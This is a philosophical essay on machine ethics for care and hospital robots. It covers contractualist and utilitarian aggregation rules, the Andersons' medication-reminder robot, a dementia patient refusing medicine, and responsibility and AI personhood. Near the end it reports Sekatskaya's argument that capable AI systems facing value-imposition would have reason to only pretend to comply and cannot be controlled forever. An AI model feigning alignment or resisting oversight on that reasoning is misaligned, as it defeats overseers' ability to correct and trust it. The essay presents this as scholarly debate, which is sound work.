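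The studies give less support to Rawls's argument from caution. Suppose the assistant could add 12 units to the best-placed player's harvest or 6 to the worst-placed player's. A self-interested player with an equal chance of having each field would expect to gain 3 units from the first option and 1.5 from the second, so she would choose the first unless she was very averse to risk. But neither participants' attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained their choices. Participants behind the veil were more likely to mention fairness unprompted. The veil may therefore have worked by making people think about fairness, whereas Rawls's parties are supposed to choose out of self-interest.

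Participants could choose only between two principles, and the stakes were small. Other experiments have had different results. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) cites work by Bruner in which people preferred the option with the highest total to the one that was best for the worst-off. Many people may want something between the two.

### Adding utilities or multiplying them

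Moore, Choi and Levine tested one such compromise, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. The method comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Suppose a robot can follow one of two rules. The first gives one person a utility of 10 and another a utility of 1, and the second gives each of them 5. The first rule has the higher sum (11 against 10), but the second has the higher product (25 against 10), so a robot using this method would follow the second.

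| | Sum | Product | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rule (10, 1)** | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| **Second rule (5, 5)** | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Adding favours the first rule, and multiplying favours the second. The product responds to proportional changes, so raising someone from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising someone else from 5 to 10. For groups of different sizes, if group $a$ has a share $b_a$ of the population and gets utility $u_a$, the two methods choose the option with the highest value of

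$$\sum_a b_a u_a \qquad \text{or} \qquad \prod_a u_a^{\,b_a}.$$

Both belong to a family of rules with a single setting, $\alpha$, for how strongly they favour equality. For groups of equal size and $\alpha$ other than 1, the rule maximizes

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_a u_a^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the sum. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it ranks options as the product does, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches maximin. In the example, the second rule wins once $\alpha$ is above about 0.22, so even a mild preference for equality is enough to reject the first.

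Moore and colleagues asked people recruited online to imagine that a health department wanted their opinion on three proposals. The proposals affected three equally large groups, for example by reducing the cost of a medical visit or adding years of life. In one case the savings in dollars were:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal 1** | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
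| **Proposal 2** | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| **Proposal 3** | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, and the conditions differed in the charts shown with the numbers. Where the two methods disagreed, people strongly preferred the proposal with the highest product. Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models, including GPT-4, and found important differences between the models' judgements and people's. Newer models may match people's judgements more closely, but a robot that relied on such a model to settle a conflict between two wards might choose a compromise that most people would reject.

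The preference for the product may be partly due to the question, which asked for the "best compromise". Someone who thinks proposal 2 is the best policy could still call proposal 3 the best compromise. The two methods also disagreed in only about 17 per cent of a set of scenarios with random numbers.

Moore and colleagues call the product a contractualist method. In the terms used here it is closer to contractarianism, because Nash's theory multiplies each party's gain over having no agreement. Moore and colleagues gave every group the same fallback, but real parties' fallbacks often differ. If the first person in the earlier example would have 4 without an agreement and the second would have nothing, the first rule gives gains of 6 and 1, with a product of 6. The second rule gives gains of 1 and 5, with a product of 5. The unequal rule now has the higher product because the first person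 has a stronger bargaining position.

The product has the advantage of not needing a common scale. If someone recorded the second person's utilities in units a tenth the size, the options would become (10, 10) and (5, 50). The second rule would now have the higher sum, 55 compared with 20, although nothing had changed for either person. It has the higher product on either scale.

### Approximating an agreement

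A robot can't ask people to negotiate an agreement every time two of them want the lift. Sydney Levine and colleagues address this problem in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, which treats rules as approximations of an agreement. They propose that an AI should choose among several ways of approximating that agreement and put in more effort when accuracy matters more.

The cheapest method is to follow an existing rule, such as letting people leave the lift before others enter. If the rule doesn't fit, the AI can imagine how the parties would negotiate. If the stakes are high enough, it can ask them. One way to express the choice is to pick the method $m$ with the lowest value of

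$$c(m) + e(m)\,s$$

where $c(m)$ is the cost of using the method, $e(m)$ is the chance that it gives a result the parties would not have agreed to, and $s$ is the harm if that happens. The formula and the numbers in the next table are only an illustration.

| Method | Cost | Chance of error | Total if $s=1$ | Total if $s=50$ | Total if $s=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a rule | 0.01 | 10% | **0.11** | 5.01 | 100.01 |
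| Simulate a negotiation | 0.5 | 4% | 0.54 | **2.50** | 40.50 |
| Ask the people affected | 20 | 1% | 20.01 | 20.50 | **30.00** |

The robot should follow the rule when the stakes are low, simulate a negotiation when they are moderate, and ask people when the stakes are high. This approach gives contract theorists a reason to value simple rules that doesn't depend on adding up well-being. It also specifies when the robot should stop relying on a rule, which AutoRT's fixed list did not.

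The robot has to estimate the stakes before it chooses a method, and it may miss a danger that a person would have pointed out. The chance of error in a simulated negotiation is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe an agreement that never took place. Researchers could compare simulated negotiations with real ones in a sample of cases, although real negotiators may settle for less than they would under fair conditions.

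### Simulated consent and missing parties

In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The objection applies at least as strongly to robots. If a robot predicts that a patient would let it move her bag, she still hasn't given permission, and she may have reasons to refuse that the robot doesn't know about.

Contract theorists can reply that imagined agreement was never meant to replace actual consent. Rawls and Scanlon use it to test whether a principle can be justified to everyone. Levine and colleagues can add that a robot can still seek actual consent when the stakes justify the effort of asking for it. These replies work well for minor matters. Most people would move a stranger's bag out of a lift door without asking, and few owners would mind. But nobody may borrow the stranger's car just because they are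 sure she would agree, since that decision is hers. So a robot also has to recognise which choices belong to a particular person, and it can't do that just by estimating that an action would cause little harm.

A simulated person also can't complain or change her mind as a real person can when she has someone to complain to. This is a reason to keep Rahwan's monitoring even where a simulation seems accurate. When patients repeatedly object to something the robot predicted they would accept, the hospital has evidence that the simulation is wrong.

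The result depends on who is counted, whether the people are real or simulated. Suppose the hospital must decide whether its robot may give spoken warnings in the corridors at night. The warnings help nurses and porters avoid collisions but wake patients. The utilities in this example are invented.

| | Nurses | Porters | Patients | Sum for staff | Product for staff | Sum for all | Product for all |
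|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spoken warnings** | 8 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 17 | 64 |
| **Flashing light only** | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 16 | 150 |

If the hospital consults only its staff, the sum and the product both favour spoken warnings. If it also consults the patients, the product favours the light, but the sum still favours the warnings. A veil of ignorance doesn't correct for leaving out the patients if the hospital tells everyone behind it that they will be either a nurse or a porter.

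Sermanet and colleagues say the voters must represent the right audience for each place, and Levine and colleagues want agreements that diverse stakeholders would endorse. Both approaches require someone to first list who these people are. A hospital could start with everyone who regularly comes within reach or earshot of the robot, and let people who think they have been left out ask to be added.

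## Care robots, patients who cannot bargain and machines that cannot consent

Some patients can't ask for a say in how a hospital's robots should behave. Suppose a care robot brings Ruth, who has dementia, her evening heart tablet, and she refuses it. She may believe she has already taken it, or dislike how dizzy it makes her. The robot can accept her refusal, remind her later, call a nurse, or hide the tablet in her pudding.

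### The Andersons' reminder robot

Around 2010 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to respond when patients refused medicine. In their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, they wrote that it was, to their knowledge, the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. Nao could find a patient, bring the medicine, give reminders and e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor.

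The robot weighed its duties to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of going without it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons treated these as prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that people should fulfil unless another duty outweighs them.

They did not decide for themselves which duty should win. They gave a learning program a set of cases in which experts had judged what was right, and the program used inductive logic to find a principle that fitted the judgements. An earlier program of theirs, MedEthEx, had done the same in 2006 for health workers whose patients refuse treatment. The two principles differ in a way that matters for Ruth:

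- The MedEthEx principle, which Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, quotes, tells a health worker to challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous. Accepting it must also either cause some harm or cost the patient a large benefit.
- The robot's principle was to challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare.

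The robot's principle does not cover whether the patient is thinking clearly. The Andersons assumed the patient would be a competent adult, so they did not design the robot for someone like Ruth.

All the learning took place before the robot met a patient. For each medicine, the overseer entered when to take it, the greatest harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also entered the greatest benefit of the medicine and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot used these figures to update its three duties as time passed. Suppose a missed tablet does at most 4 units of harm, after eight hours, and the harm builds up steadily. It reaches 1 unit after two hours and 3 after six, so a robot might give a reminder at the first point and e-mail the doctor at the second. For a vitamin pill that does almost no harm to miss, it might never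 send an e-mail. (The numbers and the steady rise are invented, but the real robot also notified the overseer only when the patient could suffer harm or lose considerable benefit.)

The Andersons credited act utilitarianism with showing that a plausible moral theory can be computed, but rejected it because it has trouble with justice and can sacrifice one person for the majority. They started from cases instead because nobody has found general principles that everyone accepts, whereas ethicists mostly agree about particular cases in a narrow field. This reasoning also counts against building a robot on rule utilitarianism or social contract theory, though their article discusses neither. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons thought machines should not decide alone.

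This was a sensible start. But a principle drawn from experts' judgements doesn't explain why those judgements are right, so it gives little guidance when the experts disagree about a patient.

### A general rule for refusals

A rule utilitarian would ask what would happen if every care robot followed the same rule about refusals. The next table compares four rules over 100 refusals, 10 of them dangerous. A missed dose costs 50 units of well-being in a dangerous case and 1 unit in any other. Repeated reminders and hidden tablets each get nine doses in ten taken. A single reminder works in half of the harmless cases, and a nurse succeeds in nine out of ten dangerous ones. (All the numbers are invented.)

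| Rule | Loss from missed doses | Distress and nurses' time | Lost trust | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every refusal | 590 | 0 | 0 | 590 |
| Remind until the patient gives in | 59 | 400 | 200 | 659 |
| Hide the tablet in food | 59 | 0 | 500 | 559 |
| Remind once, and call a nurse if missing the dose is dangerous | 95 | 150 | 0 | 245 |

Without the column for trust, hiding the tablet would be the best rule by far. A calculation about Ruth alone might well leave trust out, because she may never notice the tablet and might soon forget it if she did. But other residents would learn what care robots do, and some would stop accepting food from them. People who fear developing dementia would have another reason to fear it. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan give the example of a robot that deceives a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine, to show how machines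 that act for moral reasons could become less trustworthy.

The best rule in the table is close to the one the Andersons' robot followed, so a rule utilitarian could defend that robot even though it never used the theory. But if hiding tablets reduced trust by less than 186 units, hiding them would become the best rule, so a rule utilitarian has no objection in principle to tricking Ruth.

### Can a contract protect Ruth?

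In a contract for mutual advantage like Gauthier's, Ruth has nothing to bargain with. The care home, the manufacturer and the insurer could agree to hide her tablets because it saves money, and only someone with bargaining power who cared about her could stop them.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argued that contract theories treat two questions as one: who chooses a society's principles, and whom those principles are for. People who can't take part in the choice then get only what the others decide to give them. Nussbaum had in mind people with severe mental disabilities, and animals. If the care home has a cat, a contract among the residents protects it from the robot's wheels only if some of them are fond of it, whereas a utilitarian counts the cat's pain directly.

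One answer is to appoint a trustee, such as Ruth's daughter, to negotiate for her. This works in law, but it doesn't help Gauthier much. A trustee for someone with nothing to offer has nothing to bargain with, so self-interested parties have no reason to listen to her unless they already care about Ruth.

A trustee also has to decide which of Ruth's wishes to represent. Suppose Ruth wrote ten years ago that she would always want her heart medicine, but now pushes it away every evening. Ronald Dworkin thought that wishes a person formed while competent should generally prevail, while the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gave more weight to the patient's present interests. A robot that takes instructions from the daughter will act on whichever view she holds.

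Rawls has a better answer for Ruth, because the parties in his original position don't know their intelligence or strength. In *A Theory of Justice* he argued that they would insure themselves against losing their reason by letting others act for them if that happened. Those others should follow the person's settled preferences if these are known and not irrational. Someone who might develop dementia would probably want the robot to call a nurse when refusing is dangerous and leave her in peace when it is harmless.

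Extending this to people who have never been able to form settled preferences is harder, and Rawls set aside the most difficult cases by assuming that everyone's abilities fall within a normal range. He also left animals outside his theory of justice, although he thought cruelty to them was wrong. A defender of the theory could extend the veil of ignorance so that the parties don't know their species. But Rawls's parties must choose principles they can keep to afterwards, which a party who turned out to be an animal could not do.

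Scanlon's contract depends less on ability because nobody bargains in it. He includes human beings who can't reason because he thinks being born to human parents is a strong reason to give someone the same status as other people. He also considers letting trustees object on behalf of animals that feel pain, but doesn't settle the matter. Someone speaking for Ruth could reasonably reject the rule of reminding her until she gives in, because it would upset her every evening and save the home only a little of a nurse's time. She could also object to the hidden tablet even if nobody else ever lost trust.

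Scanlon's theory therefore protects Ruth well, but only because he has already decided that she counts. The contract helps to work out what people owe her without establishing that they owe her anything. A utilitarian likewise has to assume that her well-being matters before including it in the total.

### Whether the robot should decide at all

Sharkey thinks robots should stay out of situations that require moral competence. She would describe the Andersons' work as work on patient reminders, and she worries that calling such machines ethical helps people forget their own responsibility for them. In her view, moral competence is needed where there is no single correct answer and someone has to understand the social situation. Her list of its components, borrowed from the psychologist Bertram Malle, includes a system of norms, moral feeling and the ability to explain a decision. In 2017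 she found no machine that came close to having this competence. A robot can't interpret Ruth's refusal if it can't tell whether she is frightened, confused or tired of taking orders.

Formosa and Ryan reply to critics who want machines to be safe rather than moral. They point out that a robot built only for safety might try to make patients take their medicine every time, even those who have decided against it. They would let a machine make moral decisions when safety conflicts with another value, such as autonomy, and leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

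By that test, Ruth's robot should usually call someone if a nurse is down the corridor. The case for letting it decide is stronger if Ruth lives alone and nobody can come before morning. Formosa and Ryan themselves urge caution with vulnerable people. They note that robots could become an excuse for neglecting isolated old people, and that carers who leave moral decisions to machines may lose their skill at making them.

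Even a robot that leaves every decision to a nurse needs a rule for when to call one. Sharkey could accept such a rule because people chose it and remain responsible for it. Her objection limits what the robot may judge for itself, but designers can still use either theory to choose the rule.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), several machine ethicists reply separately to the same critics, and they don't all agree. Adam Poulsen would give care robots limited moral freedom, with safety always first. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control if she is about to hit something. A medicine robot designed this way could adapt the timing and tone of its reminders to Ruth, but could not delay a call about a dangerous missed dose.

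Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, thinks that today's healthcare robots need no moral reasoning, because programmers can turn moral principles into rules of the form "if these are the facts, do this". He thinks a robot that is supposed to make patients feel loved might be an exception. The Andersons, also contributors, think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them.

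There is little evidence from care itself. Poulsen reports a study with 102 participants in which a care robot that respected each user's values proved acceptable and usable, but this doesn't show whether patients would be healthier or calmer with one. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, wrote in the same 2019 paper that no explicit ethical agents were in real-world use and that only a handful existed, as laboratory prototypes. He wanted public consultation before anyone deployed such agents.

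Engineers could now give a robot the Andersons' principle as an English sentence, but the robot would still have to see what was happening in the room. In the Robocurve trials described earlier, blurred camera images alone made robots exceed the accepted level of risk in most attempts.

### Whose rules are they?

Suppose the robot calls the nurse too late and Ruth has a stroke. Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, argues that the robot bears no responsibility. He starts with a mousetrap, which follows a rule that people gave it. For any machine $S_0$, one can trace what supplied its rules ($S_1$), what supplied the rules of $S_1$ ($S_2$), and so on. If every chain reaches people outside the system after a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent, and those people bear all the responsibility.

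Learning doesn't change this. The Andersons' robot got its principle from a learning program, but people gave that program its method and its cases. Adding more machines between people and the robot wouldn't change it either, just as a mousetrap would be the same mousetrap if it were built by a machine that another machine had built.

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya points out in *Against Coercion* (2026) that the concepts and behavioural rules inside a modern language model emerge in training and aren't written by engineers. Hew's test would still hold people responsible, because they wrote the training procedure. But the test is less convincing when he applies it to humans, who also get many of their rules from others, such as parents and teachers. Hew avoids denying that humans are moral agents by counting ordinary adults among the suppliers of their own rules. He allows that a machine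 that could rewrite the source of its own rules might qualify too, though he thought such a machine was beyond foreseeable technology.

In practice, the Andersons agree with Hew. In their reply in Poulsen and colleagues, they write that their machines are not full ethical agents and that blame should fall on the people who design and build them. Formosa and Ryan accept that there may be cases where nobody is fully responsible, but they think regulation can deal with these cases, for example by making owners or manufacturers legally liable. They compare this to how a dog's owner can be responsible for what the dog does. Legal liability would get Ruth compensation, though it may not satisfy relatives who want someone punished.

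Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, has a different worry. He argues that an agent deserves moral praise only if it follows moral rules because it accepts them as good reasons, and could have done otherwise. His account has three levels of belief, which would apply to Ruth's robot like this:

1. Telling Ruth that the tablet is a sweet would get her to swallow it.
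2. Deceiving her is wrong.
3. The belief that deceiving her is wrong is a good reason not to do it.

A robot that can form the third belief can also give it up. It might notice that its moral rules are incomplete or conflict, and conclude that they are not worth following. Designers could prevent this by making the robot unable to question its rules, if that is technically possible. The robot would then be safe but not praiseworthy. Podschwadek says it would be good only in the way a sharp knife is a good knife.

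That is good enough for a care robot. Ruth's family needs it to call the nurse reliably, and neither rule utilitarians nor contract theorists require it to deserve praise for doing so. But the argument matters if anyone wants the robot to enter a contract, because a party to a contract has to be able to refuse.

### Obeying a contract and being a party to one

Suppose Ruth's daughter, the care home and the manufacturer agree that the robot will remind Ruth once and then call a nurse if the missed dose is dangerous. The robot carries out this agreement without being a party to it. To be a party, it would have to accept the terms, be able to turn them down, and have interests that the agreement could serve.

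Several recent proposals about contracts and AI require machines only to obey. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would use contract law to govern AI agents, and lists among the advantages that this doesn't depend on an agent's benevolence or preferences. It draws on work by Tan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, who doubt that a reward function can capture even one person's values. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* likewise uses agreement among people to guide machines.

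*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls for a "new social contract" with artificial agents that implies no rights, personhood or moral status for them. Under it, people should be able to measure and audit the agents, see their limits, and keep a record of their failures. Ruth's family could reasonably demand all this from the company that supplies the robot. But the robot doesn't agree to these terms or get anything in return, so this is hardly a contract with the robot.

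Other writers want AI systems to be parties. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports an argument by Salib and Goldstein for giving AI systems economic rights like those of legal persons. Corporations are legal persons, so they can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, even though they are not conscious.

Sekatskaya asks readers to imagine waking up as an intelligent being whose designers threaten to destroy it unless it adopts their values. She says she would mistrust them, and she thinks capable AI systems in that position would have reason to only pretend to adopt those values. She leaves open whether such systems are conscious, but as a functionalist she holds that a system has beliefs and goals if its internal states play the same role that beliefs and goals play in people.

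On this basis, she regards current reasoning models as emergent agents, and expects later ones with lasting identities and stable personalities to be capable of free action. She thinks people can't forever control systems that are faster and more intelligent than them. She therefore proposes a mutually beneficial contract between humans and AI systems, with legal personhood for the systems.

Hew's argument suggests that if the manufacturer shapes what the robot wants, it can train the robot to accept any terms, or to demand a fee that goes to the manufacturer. The company would then be on both sides of the bargain. Sekatskaya can reply that training doesn't give companies such precise control, but a robot whose wishes are partly accidental is not clearly a better negotiator.

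Legal personhood could also make it harder to compensate Ruth. If the robot were liable for calling the nurse late, her family might win a case against a machine that has no money to pay damages. Legislators could prevent this by requiring insurance or keeping the manufacturer liable as well, but the family would then depend on people and companies for compensation, as they do now.

Another difficulty comes from Sekatskaya's own case against control, which relies partly on the claim that people can't reliably detect when a complex system is only pretending to comply. If so, they can't reliably tell whether it is keeping a contract either, and Gauthier's bargain works only when the parties can recognise well enough who is disposed to cooperate. Her best reply is that a system that benefits from the contract has less reason to cheat. That would help, but people would need evidence of what the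 system could gain by keeping or breaking the contract.

A contract for mutual advantage would also admit AI systems based on what they can offer or threaten. A capable care robot might then get a place in the negotiations while Ruth still had none. A machine that could suffer but had no power would be as badly off as she is.

A rule utilitarian would ask instead whether the robot has any well-being. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* cites Sebo and Long, who argue that people should give some AI systems moral consideration by 2030. It also cites others who would give even basic learning programs a little consideration, comparable to what simple animals receive. If they are right, a rule about refusals would have to account for the robot's interests as well as Ruth's, even though neither could sign an agreement.
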